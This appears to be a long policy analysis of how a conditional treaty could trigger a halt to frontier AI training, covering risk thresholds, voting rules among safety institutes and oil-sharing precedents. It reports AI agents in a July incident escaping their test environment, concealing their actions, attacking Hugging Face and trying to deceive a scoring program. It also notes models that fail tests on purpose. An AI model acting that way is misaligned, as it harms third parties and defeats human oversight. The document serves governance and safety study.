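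The TIME article gives no source for its figure. A likely source is *Safety and Operational Benefits of Risk-Informed Initiatives* (Gaertner, Canavan and True, 2008), published by the Electric Power Research Institute, the American power industry's research body. According to that paper, the calculated average for US reactors had fallen to 2 in 100,000 a year, or 0.002%, by 2005. If TIME's number comes from there, it is an estimate of how well reactors were doing. The limit, in so far as there was one, was five times higher.

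| Nuclear figure, per reactor and year | As odds | As a percentage | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage goal | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | A regulator's target |
| Average US core damage risk, 2005 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.002% | A calculated estimate |
| Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | A regulator's guideline |
| Core damage, from accidents worldwide | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 | 0.01% to 0.2% | A range of statistical estimates |

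Neither of the numbers the Observatory chose refers to a public catastrophe. Core damage means that enough fuel is damaged to threaten public health if the radioactive material escapes, according to a guide by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A containment building around the core normally keeps that material in. At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of the core melted, but the containment held back nearly all the radioactivity. For accidents that release a lot of radioactivity, the NRC proposed a guideline a hundred times stricter than the core damage goal.

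The closest AI equivalent to reactor core damage is something like what happened in July, a serious failure inside a system that people can still shut down. Permanent loss of control has no nuclear equivalent, because even the worst reactor accident leaves most of the world unharmed. Anyone who takes the nuclear comparison seriously should therefore want the limit for permanent loss of control to be below one in a million, at least twenty times stricter than TIME's limit.

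TIME would apply its limit to each model, so the total risk would grow with the number of models. If fifty models each just met the limit, and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one escaped control within ten years would be about 1%. At 0.01% a year each, it would be nearly 5%. Few people would accept those odds for human extinction, even if societies might accept them for reactor core damage.

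#### Why nobody can calculate it for AI

Reactor engineers estimate the probability of core damage by breaking an accident into steps, such as a pipe bursting, a pump failing to start or an operator missing an alarm. They estimate a probability for each step, largely from the operating record of thousands of similar parts, and then combine the probabilities along every path that leads to core damage. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), no method existed for quantifying the safety of ordinary commercial reactors until 1975. Before then, regulators relied on pessimistic assumptions and several layers of protection.

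AI developers have no comparable parts catalogue. Nobody can list all the ways a model might escape control, and a failure rate from one model may not hold for the next, which arrives a few months later. Developers would also need about 150,000 model-years without a single loss of control to confirm a risk of 1 in 50,000 with 95% confidence from the record alone.

Unlike a pump in a nuclear plant, a capable model may also look for weak points in its safeguards, which makes it more like a saboteur. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. That omission suggests that the risk from a capable model would be hard to quantify, since the nuclear industry had the most developed methods for calculating risk.

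Even for reactors, specialists are wary of very small risk estimates. In a 1990 study of five American plants, NRC analysts advised caution about calculated core damage risks below 1 in 100,000 a year, and TIME's figure is only twice that threshold. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, think the method is weakest at estimating a plant's total risk, and recommend checking it against real accidents and near misses. The worldwide accident record gives a risk 5 to 100 times TIME's figure, although it combines very different reactors.

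American regulators also rely less on numerical goals than TIME would. The NRC uses its safety goals to judge whether its rules as a whole are strict enough, and told its staff not to base individual licensing decisions on them. It introduced the 1-in-10,000 goal as a provisional guideline, left it out of the final policy statement in 1986, and later restored it as a secondary target. The staff then spent several years trying to write a practical definition of a "large release", a much less vague term than "too close to loss of control", and gave up in 1993.

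A risk estimate may still be useful for checking claims. A model that has one incident a year as serious as July's stays within TIME's 0.002% limit only if fewer than one in 50,000 such incidents would end in loss of control. No developer could show that today. Applied strictly, the limit would have stopped the research model after July, and probably before, because OpenAI could not have shown so low a risk in June either. But a developer that objected could change a few assumptions and produce a smaller number, and there is no accepted method for proving that number wrong.

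### Incidents

Governments may find an actual breach harder to dismiss than a test or a forecast. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people will respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to be required to report incidents. An incident trigger also covers failures that testers did not anticipate.

Incidents are already common, which makes a trigger hard to define. METR had documented dozens besides the Hugging Face incident, at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The treaty would need a severity threshold, because if every escape from a test environment triggered a worldwide halt, frontier training might have stopped several times this year.

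Damage is the obvious yardstick, but it depends too much on luck. Agents have since attacked a German wiki, a gym's booking site and an Australian government healthcare site, all without significant damage, as 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports. The same behaviour at a bank or a hospital could have been far more costly. It would be better to grade how badly control failed:

- how many agents acted together, and for how long before anyone noticed,
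- whether they pursued aims beyond their task,
- whether they hid what they were doing,
- whether people could stop them.

The July incident involved large-scale, concealed and unauthorised action, but no signs of resistance to shutdown. A treaty that required the first three features would have halted training, while one that required signs of resistance to shutdown would have let it continue. Motive might matter too, because an agent that cheats to pass a test is a different problem from one that acts to keep itself running. METR wants companies to log incidents and investigate the worst of them to find out what drove the agents.

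Developers can dispute an incident more easily than it seems because they hold the evidence. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the detailed reports came out on 26 August, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company had still not disclosed everything. The outside investigators examined activity from 7 to 13 July, although the agents remained active until the 19th. Cotra could not rule out that the agents had altered older records after the 13th. An institute that had to decide in the last week of July would have judged an attack that appeared to involve a handful of agents but actually involved hundreds. Once a report can stop a company's own training, the company also has a reason to understate the incident or investigate it less thoroughly.

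An incident trigger also takes effect only after an incident has happened. It is useless for permanent loss of control, because nobody could then act on the finding. Cotra doubts that the next warning will be as clear as the one in July. The July agents were trying to deceive a scoring program, and a group that tried to deceive people might leave much less evidence.

### Who has to prove what

Every candidate trigger leaves room for argument, so a lot depends on who bears the burden of proof. When the evidence is inconclusive, training continues if regulators must show that a model is dangerous, but halts if developers must show that it is safe.

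Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, thinks a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but that passing is much weaker evidence of danger. A model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon, so a company could easily rebut a government that tried to stop it on such evidence. Righetti therefore wants tests hard enough that a positive result would convince policymakers and the public. His example is a randomised trial in which some non-experts get the model and others don't, to see who could make a bioweapon. He says test designers should imagine a result that would settle the matter, then work backwards to a practical test.

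A comparable test for loss of control might put a model in a sealed copy of a company's network and see whether it can keep itself running for a week while the company's real security staff try to shut it down. A minister could understand the result without being familiar with AI benchmarks.

A model that passes a hard test is already dangerous, so a hard test raises the alarm later than an easier one would. A treaty meant to halt training *near* the point of danger therefore needs tests a step or two easier than the convincing one. Hard tests are also risky to run, as OpenAI found when a very difficult hacking test turned into a real attack. Righetti's first premise is weaker now too, because a model that recognises a test can fail it on purpose.

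Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil put the burden of proof on developers, as regulators do in other high-risk industries. Ideally, a developer would prove that it understands how its system reaches conclusions. They concede that nobody can do this yet and would accept broader risk assessments instead.

The usual method is a safety case, in which the developer lists the hazards, works out how each could lead to harm, and describes its protections. In the simplest kind, the developer argues that tests indicate the model cannot do the dangerous thing. Britain's institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI have published a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. After July, it would not work for the strongest models. Their developers have to argue that the protections would hold even against a model able to attack them, which is much harder to show. Marie Buhl and colleagues hope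 that mathematical models and formal proofs will eventually provide some of the evidence.

OpenAI could have written a credible safety case in the spring. It had tested and validated the environment meant to contain the agents, and it had effective software for monitoring their reasoning. But the environment had unknown flaws, and the monitoring was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have triggered an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An institute that read the safety case beforehand might well have approved it.

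A safety case could still have helped if it had been set to lapse when any of its assumptions failed. In late May, OpenAI's own staff saw the assumption that agents could not reach the internet fail. Under such a rule, the company would have had to stop and explain about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. This seems the most promising use of a safety case in a conditional treaty, because the institute would only have to notice that something the developer had ruled out had occurred, rather than measure how close loss of control was.

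OpenAI has adopted a small version of this rule. When its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Training continues by default until something specific goes wrong, and then the burden of proof shifts to those who want to continue. A treaty could apply the same approach on a larger scale. It could use compute to determine which models need a safety case, and require a developer to stop after a failed test or a serious incident until it has repaired the case. False alarms would be frequent, but most would delay only one model at one company. A general halt would need a stronger trigger, perhaps the same failure at several developers at once.

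*The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a US bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require developers to publish safety cases, report critical incidents and undergo audits. A second bill, by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut down their systems quickly in an emergency, including a "loss of control scenario". But publishing a safety case is much easier than getting it accepted, and a treaty that relied on safety cases would need someone with the authority to reject them.

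## Deciding that the trigger has been reached

A failed test or a broken safety case does not halt training until somebody with authority declares that the trigger has been reached. The Observatory wants the AI safety institutes to make that declaration, but in late 2026 no institute can order a company to stop training. The American institute has no permanent director, and the British one gets access to new models only with the companies' permission.

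### Why the Observatory chose the institutes

The Observatory argues for the institutes in TIME on the grounds that they have testing skill, which they could develop further, and that, as public bodies, they are independent of the laboratories.

The stronger argument is about skill, because a new treaty agency would need years to assemble staff comparable to the British institute's. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, and that safety nonprofits around the world use its testing tools. The institute attracts good technical people although it pays less than the companies. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

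Using public examiners also has a practical benefit. Some tests require access to a model's inner workings, which are a trade secret and a target for spies. Merlin Stein and colleagues, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, would leave such tests to public examiners with security clearances.

The weak point of a public testing body is its independence. It earns nothing from the models it tests, but it answers to a government that may badly want its own companies to stay ahead. It is also not fully independent of the companies if it needs their permission to see anything.

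### What the institutes can do in late 2026

The American center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the government hired a director and dismissed them within days. The successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). Since then the head of the parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has also served as acting director.

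CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, but the White House has been drawing it closer. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to work under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to a report by The Information that Reuters summarised in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News reported that some critics worry the center's findings could now be softened to suit the technology industry, while others expect it to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen. The president would learn very quickly of a finding that loss of control is near, and could suppress it just as quickly.

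The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began to ask why. China would have little reason to halt its own training because of test results it could not read. Washington may also listen to a body other than CAISSI. In October a White House task force under the director of national intelligence was given 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

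The British institute has far more money, but no more legal power. It describes itself as a research organisation within a government department on the web page of de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). It cannot compel any company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that even its voluntary access has been under threat. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), an inquiry by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concluded that goodwill does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents. Goodwill also does not guarantee that anyone will act if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees. The committee also wanted better controls on training and on models that companies use internally before release, such as the research model behind most of the July attack.

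Ministers are close to the AI Security Institute's leadership. Jade Leung became both its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Sharing a scarce expert is sensible, but under a treaty the same person might help write the finding that the trigger has been reached and then advise the government on how to respond.

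The European Union has the most extensive legal powers in this area. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and fine companies that refuse. The AI Act also lets the Commission restrict a model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Act's list of measures does not include an order to stop a training run, and the Act does not cover purely military systems. The Observatory's 2025 treaty would ideally cover military models as well.

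Five Chinese organisations do the work of an AI safety institute: a research academy under the industry ministry, a standards committee, a university institute, and two laboratories, one in Shanghai and one in Beijing. None of them is a regulator. The two laboratories also build large models, so they would be judging a field in which they compete. An order to stop would more plausibly come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which registers chatbots and similar services before the public can use them.

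An international network has linked the American, British, EU and several other AI safety institutes since November 2024. China was not a founding member. The founders set the network up to compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but gave it no power to bind its members and no procedure for voting on whether loss of control is near.

To give the institutes the job that the Observatory has in mind, legislatures would need to change at least four things:

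- Developers would have to open their models to examiners during training as well as shortly before release.
- Some agency would need the power, and the duty, to order a halt once the institutes make their finding.
- Institutes would need the right to publish a finding without asking a minister.
- Their heads would need protection from dismissal for making one.

A US House committee advanced a bill in June to put the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make the center harder to abolish, but a secure budget would not give it authority over training. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Congress to give the center at least $84 million a year and a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. It also recommends a staff of 184 and wants the center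 to place people inside the laboratories, but even this much larger center would only advise.

Protection from dismissal may be the hardest of the four to provide in America. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that Congress could not shield the head of the consumer finance bureau from removal by the president, because so much executive power lay with one person. A director who could stop the country's largest AI companies from training would probably fall under the same rule. Congress could let the center establish the facts and leave the order to the Commerce Secretary, but a president could still replace the director to prevent an unwelcome finding.

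### A warning without a halt

At the end of November, the British institute did something close to what it would do under the treaty. Its directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI might outpace people's ability to supervise it if nothing changed, and that they saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

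Burnham took the warning seriously, read from it to a parliamentary committee and spoke of a dangerous tipping point. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the measures that followed. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, built on four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. The institute will offer its expertise to other countries. The measures do not include a halt to training, and Britain could not have halted much of it, since most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China.

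Burnham believed the warning and said so in public, but chose committees and diplomacy. No treaty obliged the prime minister to do more, so it would be unfair to call the response a failure. It does suggest that an advisory finding may not lead to stronger action, even when a leader believes it.

The directors also wrote that they "remain highly uncertain". Scientists should admit uncertainty, but a treaty needs a yes or a no. The same directors could honestly have voted either way on whether loss of control was near, depending on whether the treaty required them to find it likely or merely impossible to rule out. The treaty therefore has to state a standard of proof. Better still, each institute could report a probability, say 15%, and the treaty could fix in advance which probabilities count as a vote for a halt. A government that disliked the result would then have to dispute the probability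 and couldn't simply call the experts undecided.

### Who else could decide

OpenAI objects to leaving such decisions to the industry. In June 2026, a day before Anthropic called for an option to pause, OpenAI argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules and safeguards. It also said that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by experts, must decide which risks society accepts. The Institute for Progress thinks only political leaders who answer to voters have the legitimacy to move talent and computing power away from dangerous research.

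This is a serious objection to letting a handful of civil servants halt an industry. But a parliament that ratifies the treaty has already made the political choice that training should stop if danger reaches a stated level. The institutes are left with a mostly factual question, though whether danger is "near" is never purely factual, and lawmakers cannot foresee everything they might want to weigh when the decision comes. OpenAI's wording raises another difficulty, because a treaty with China cannot make democratic government a condition for taking part in the decision.

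Heads of government could decide by telephone within hours, and their orders would carry weight at home. But they would be deciding under pressure from falling share prices, company chiefs and the suspicion that a rival was cheating. States agree on a trigger in advance partly to avoid depending on their leaders' nerve that day.

Diplomats from all the parties could meet and share responsibility for the decision, but they act slowly. In Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's draft treaty, the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the compute threshold. That pace might be enough for that purpose, but it is far too slow for deciding that loss of control is near. If the meeting worked by consensus, any state could also block the decision.

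Unlike a treaty body, the UN Security Council can bind every member of the United Nations, including states that never signed the treaty, so a company could not escape a halt by moving to one of those states. But a decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so the United States and China, both permanent members, could each block a finding about their own laboratories. The Council would be more useful for extending a halt to other countries once those two had agreed on it.

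Some researchers put their hopes in the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose forty experts serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly asked the panel for yearly reports that inform policy but don't prescribe it, and limited its work to non-military AI. The panel has no right to examine models, but it could help governments agree beforehand on the warning signs, and perhaps nominate people to hear appeals.

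Several proposals would create a new agency. PauseAI wants an international AI safety agency, and Tolga Bilge wants a commission. Such a body could employ its own inspectors, and no single government could dismiss its head. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could have a role in inspections because it might reduce suspicion between states. But a board of governments would presumably run the agency, so national interests could still influence its decisions. The agency would also start with no staff or experience, just when AI is developing fastest.

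Private evaluators working inside the companies, as Dario Amodei proposed and OpenAI has begun to allow, would know the most and learn it first. They might have learned in late May that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet. But they depend on the company for access, and a company that regrets letting them in can obstruct their work. They should be able to alert every institute at once, but it would be odd to let them order a worldwide halt.

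The institutes still look like the best choice for making the technical finding, mainly because they already exist and can run tests. The Observatory was too quick to assume that they would be independent because they are public. Having several of them vote is one way to compensate for any lack of independence.

### How many votes

Suppose five institutes each assess whether loss of control is near. If it is, each notices with probability 0.6. If it isn't, each raises a false alarm with probability 0.1. They make their mistakes independently. The chance that exactly *k* of the five vote for a halt is then

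C(5, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(5 − *k*),

where *p* is 0.6 or 0.1 and C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* institutes out of five. If one vote is enough, for instance, the panel misses real danger only when all five institutes miss it, which happens with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The last two columns below give the results when a government tells its institute how to vote.

| Votes needed | Real danger caught | False alarm | Real danger caught if one institute always votes no | False alarm if one institute always votes yes |
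|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99% | 41% | 97% | 100% |
| 2 of 5 | 91% | 8% | 82% | 34% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 0.9% | 48% | 5% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% | 0.05% | 13% | 0.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 0.001% | 0% | 0.01% |

A panel would miss real danger more than nine times out of ten if it needed unanimity to decide that the trigger had been reached, and about one time in three if it needed a simple majority.

Whether to require fewer votes depends on how often danger is near and how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Suppose danger is near in one assessment out of twenty. Over a hundred assessments, lowering the threshold from three votes to two would catch about 1.2 more real dangers and add about 7 false alarms, which is worth doing if a missed danger is more than six times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering it from two votes to one is worth doing only if a missed danger is more than 81 times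 as bad.

People would learn to ignore the alarms if any single institute could halt training worldwide, even though 81 looks low for human extinction and the arithmetic therefore seems to favour that rule. Only about one alarm in nine would be real under the one-vote rule, compared with more than one in three under the two-vote rule and four in five under a majority. States that had sat through several pointless halts might well leave the treaty, which would then fail to stop training when the danger was real.

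#### When the institutes fail together

The assumption that the institutes make independent mistakes is probably the least realistic part of the example. If all five rely on one test and read its result in the same way, they will always vote the same way. Every voting rule then performs the same as a single institute, catching real danger 60% of the time and giving a false alarm 10% of the time.

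Suppose, as a milder case, that in 30% of the cases of real danger the model recognises the tests that all the institutes use and behaves well, so no institute detects the danger. In the remaining cases, each institute detects it with probability 6/7, which keeps its overall detection rate at 60%. A majority rule still catches real danger 68% of the time. But the one-vote rule drops from 99% to 70%, and no rule can do better, because in the other 30% of cases no institute votes that the trigger has been reached. Once the institutes share a blind spot, a treaty gains much more from giving one of them a different kind of test than from changing the number of votes required.

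The institutes would share results as well as tests. According to Marta Ziosi and colleagues, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, an institute may be able to run the most intrusive evaluations only on models developed in its own jurisdiction, so the institutes would have to recognise each other's results. For an American model, one institute would have deep access and the other four would read its report. If the American center overlooked something, or if the White House had edited the report, all five would probably base their votes on the same mistake. Joint teams with access to the model would help far more than four extra votes based on the same report, though the United States may not want Chinese examiners near the weights.

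#### When a government gives the order

A state that fears losing its lead can tell its institute to vote no. Under majority rule, the chance of catching real danger then falls from 68% to 48%. If the United States and China both do it, the chance falls to 22%, because the other three institutes must all vote yes. Under the two-vote rule, the chance stays higher, at 82% with one institute under orders and 65% with two.

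A country may also cheat by having its institute vote yes regardless of the evidence. A country without a frontier company loses little from a halt and may welcome a delay for the leaders. If one institute always votes yes, the one-vote rule produces a halt every time, and the two-vote rule gives a false alarm in a third of the assessments. A three-vote majority reduces this to 5%. The choice between two votes and three therefore depends partly on which kind of interference the parties fear more. Because trillions of dollars depend on continued training, pressure to vote no seems more likely.

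The United States and China may refuse to sign unless each can block a finding that the trigger has been reached. If a halt requires both of their institutes to agree, and both judge honestly, the rule catches real danger 36% of the time and produces a false alarm 1% of the time. It would miss most real dangers, but it may be the only rule both countries would accept. Drafters could reduce this risk by requiring both votes only for a long general halt, and fewer votes for a short pause or a halt to one model.

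### From the finding to the order

Governments will not let five state-run institutes make the final decision, but they could too easily ignore a finding that was only advisory. A workable arrangement probably lies between the two. The institutes would publish their finding to all parties simultaneously, and the duty to halt would begin automatically. Governments could overturn the finding only by a large majority vote that included states without frontier companies, and they would have to publish their reasons. Politicians would keep the final say that OpenAI and the British committee want for them, but training could not continue just because they failed to act.

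The Institute for Progress would give politicians more discretion. It wants the American center to draw up thresholds for automated AI research, but crossing one would only lead the government to consider moving resources elsewhere. That suits a country preparing its own policy, but it would be a weak promise to a rival because either side could delay a decision indefinitely.

Treaties need a rule for when the institutes reach no decision. If training continues by default, a government can prevent a finding by withholding logs or leaving its institute's director's post empty, as the American post has been since July. If training stops by default, a hostile government can cause a worldwide halt by doing nothing. A fairer rule would put the burden on whoever causes the delay. A state that denies examiners access would have to halt its own frontier training until it lets them in. An institute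 that fails to vote would be counted as voting no, which would not by itself block a finding under the two-vote rule.

Deadlines matter because governments usually act slowly. Burnham wants a G20 accord at a summit in November 2027 but has admitted that the world cannot wait that long to act. The American task force has four months just to write its report. The institutes need to assess an alarm within days, and they will make more mistakes working that quickly.

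Deciding in two stages can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. Any two of the five institutes could impose a pause of a few weeks, which would become a longer halt if at least two still saw danger after a second round of tests. If the second round is independent of the first, this process leads to a longer halt in 83% of cases where the danger is real and 0.7% of cases where it is not, compared with 68% and 0.9% for a single majority vote. The drawback is that about 8% of assessments where nothing is wrong would still trigger a short pause. Repeating the first tests would add nothing, so the institutes would have to reserve some of their methods for the second round.

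Developers would want a right of appeal, and they should have one, because the institutes will sometimes make expensive mistakes. Training would have to stay stopped during the appeal, or a company could finish the disputed model before the hearing. The appeal panel could review whether the tests were sound and whether the institutes applied the agreed standard, without repeating the whole assessment. It could also compensate developers for careless false alarms, which might make companies less desperate to prevent the vote.

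Appeals normally come from the party that has been stopped. The treaty should also allow appeals against a decision not to halt, because missing a real danger is worse than stopping for a false alarm. An outvoted institute, an evaluator inside a company or an employee with new evidence should be able to force a second vote within days, and the treaty should protect the jobs of people who do so.

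## How existing agreements with triggers have worked

States have signed agreements before with duties that apply only once a trigger is reached, to deal with oil shortages, epidemics, Iran's nuclear programme and rival battleships. None of these duties required a great power to stop a valuable programme of its own, as an AI halt would. These few hand-picked cases also can't yield a success rate, but governments and historians have documented them well enough to show where each procedure stalled.

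### Oil sharing and the 7% trigger

When Arab producers embargoed oil in 1973, the industrial countries could respond together only through the OECD, their economic organisation, which needed unanimity and so did nothing effective. Sixteen of them founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) the next year and agreed to share oil in an emergency. The legal text, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018) in its current version, has three triggers, all measured against recent average consumption:

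- If the group loses at least 7% of its supply, every member must cut its consumption by 7%, and the members share out the available oil.
- If the group loses at least 12%, the required cut rises to 10%.
- If one member loses more than 7%, it bears the first 7% itself and the others make up the rest. A country that was 12% short would get the last 5% from its partners.

The IEA's Secretariat, its permanent staff, makes the finding. It can do so before any shortage begins, as soon as it can reasonably expect one of that size. A committee of member governments then has 48 hours to meet and check the data, and another 48 to report. The Governing Board, where all members sit, then has 48 hours to meet and 48 more to object. If it does not object, the members must carry out the measures within fifteen days.

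Overruling the staff's finding requires a special majority, roughly three quarters of the members with at least 60% of the voting weight, according to the IEA's history of its first twenty years. Neither the United States nor the European Union countries together could block activation alone. The procedure takes at most 24 days. If the staff fail to make a finding, any member can take the matter to the Board, which can activate sharing by an ordinary majority. The emergency ends the same way, through a staff finding that stands unless a special majority overrules it.

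A conditional AI treaty would need something very close to this if the institutes' findings were to take effect unless governments overturned them. The founders chose it for a similar reason. They wanted civil servants to settle a factual question before politicians could stall.

The shortfall was hard to establish. The IEA's staff calculate it by subtracting disrupted supplies from normal ones. Normal supplies come from ordinary statistics, but disrupted supplies depend on company forecasts and on the staff's estimate of how much oil the world has lost, which they piece together from governments, diplomats and the industry. In 1980 the IEA's director, Ulf Lantzke, added a further test, explaining in a letter to the members that the founders had meant the system for embargoes, wars and natural disasters, not for strikes, normal market swings or shortages that would soon end. The GAO, which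 audits the US government for Congress, found data errors and no full procedure for settling price disputes, and seriously doubted that the system would work.

#### The shortage that stayed below the line

Iran's oil exports virtually stopped in December 1978, during the revolution. By March the Board expected the members to be short by about 2 million barrels a day, or 5% of their consumption. That was below the trigger, so no member had to share oil. The members instead agreed to cut demand by 5% as a group. The agreement was not legally binding and did not assign any country a share of the cut, which weakened it badly, according to the IEA's own history. Oil prices doubled during 1979 and reached about $40 a barrel by the end of 1980, after Iraq and Iran had gone to war.

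Some individual members did pass 7%. In May 1979 Sweden formally asked the Board to activate sharing on its behalf, the only such request in the agency's first twenty years. Sweden's shortfall exceeded the limit, but too few members supported activation, and the Board sent the matter back to the staff for study. The staff blamed a hard winter, Swedish price controls and technical trouble with Soviet deliveries. Several oil companies offered to help, the shortage eased, and the request lapsed. So in the one case where a country presented the required number, the other governments looked for reasons not to act on it. (The reasons may have been good ones. Price controls do drive oil away.)

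#### Why the members turned to stock releases

The 1979 crisis had done great damage without reaching the trigger, so the members' decisions in 1981 and 1984 created a looser procedure for shortages of any size. Governments consult, and each decides what to contribute, mainly by selling oil from its emergency stocks. By the time of these decisions, the stocks had grown and governments controlled more of them. Releasing stocks adds oil to the market at once and can calm panic buying, whereas sharing would have meant redirecting other people's cargoes and arguing over the price.

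This flexibility meant giving up the automatic start. According to the IEA's history, the 1984 procedure needs a political decision and therefore lacks the "fail-safe" of the original system. Without changing the treaty text, the Board went further in 1995 and decided that it would normally consider stock releases and reduced demand first, even after a supply loss large enough to trigger oil sharing.

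*IEA's Weakening System*, in *Oil & Gas Journal*, made the deeper objection that a disruption could be ruinous even if no country ever recorded a 7% loss of supply. In a working market, a country that loses one supplier outbids other buyers for oil from another, so the shortage spreads around the world as a higher price. A compute trigger for AI has a similar weakness, because as training methods improve, a model could become dangerous without reaching the threshold.

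The looser procedure got its first serious use after Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The invasion and the UN embargo removed 4.3 million barrels a day from the market. The Board met within a week and judged that other producers could fill the gap. It did not approve a plan until 11 January 1991, and the director activated it on 17 January, the day the air campaign against Iraq began. The plan called for 2.5 million barrels a day within fifteen days, 2 million of them from stocks.

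That was five and a half months after the invasion. An Oil & Gas Journal editorial, *IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil*, accused the agency of dawdling, called the 7% figure arbitrary, and predicted that Japan and Germany would probably balk if asked to share. The agency argued that the market had enough oil until the fighting threatened to reduce supply further. They can both be right, since the members did wait, but the delay did less harm than it might have.

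Later releases came faster. In September 2005, within days of Hurricane Katrina, all 26 members agreed to supply 60 million barrels, and by 2011 consultations could take as little as 24 hours, according to an IEA pamphlet (2011). Members released stocks again in 2011 and twice in 2022.

#### The largest test, in 2026

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Lessons on Energy Security after the Hormuz Crisis* estimates that this affected 18.4 million barrels a day, about a fifth of the world's oil supply, and left a shortfall of around 11 million after immediate offsets. Those figures imply a global shortfall of about 12%. The treaty's trigger depends on supplies reaching its members, not on world supply, so this does not prove that it was met. It would have been met if members bore a roughly proportional share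 of the shortfall. The IEA's *Sheltering From Oil Shocks* (2026) calls the disruption the largest in the history of the oil market, worse than the one that led to the agency's creation.

Even so, the members used the looser procedure. On 11 March, eleven days into the war, all 32 agreed to release 400 million barrels, by far the largest release ever. That would cover a shortfall of 11 million barrels a day for about 36 days. Members in Asia and Oceania made their oil available immediately, and those in Europe and the Americas started at the end of March, according to the IEA (2026). The US share, 172 million barrels, would take about 120 days to deliver.

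By mid-October the members had released some 330 million barrels, an average of about 1.5 million a day since the decision (Xinhua, *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels*, 2026). Some had supplied more than they promised in March. With diesel at record prices in many markets, the Board agreed to speed up the remaining releases and put diesel first (Abnett and Hansen, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*, 2026). The governments decided quickly and largely did what they had promised, but delivery took months.

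The IEA's members didn't quite agree on what they were responding to. The IEA insists that only physical shortages are a trigger, not prices, but the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States to Release 172 Million Barrels of Oil* (2026) announced that the members had agreed to "President Trump's request to lower energy prices". Because the trigger is loose, thirty-two governments could vote for the same action for different reasons. This is an advantage while they all want to act, but a problem once one of them wants to stop.

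Oil sharing is closer to an AI halt in legal form than the other cases are, but the burden on participants is much less similar. A member that shares oil may need its partners' oil next year, and a country that releases stocks is using oil it stored for that purpose. A company that stops a training run gets nothing comparable in return.

### Declaring a global health emergency

The International Health Regulations, a treaty binding on nearly every state, let the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) declare a "public health emergency of international concern". This requires an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response, but the treaty sets no numerical threshold. The Director-General consults a committee of outside experts and then decides alone. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus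 declared an emergency over mpox even though nine committee members opposed it and six favoured it.

An emergency declaration requires very little of governments. It allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, for instance on screening travellers, but states need not follow them, so it serves mainly as a warning. States must report dangerous outbreaks whether or not anyone has declared an emergency.

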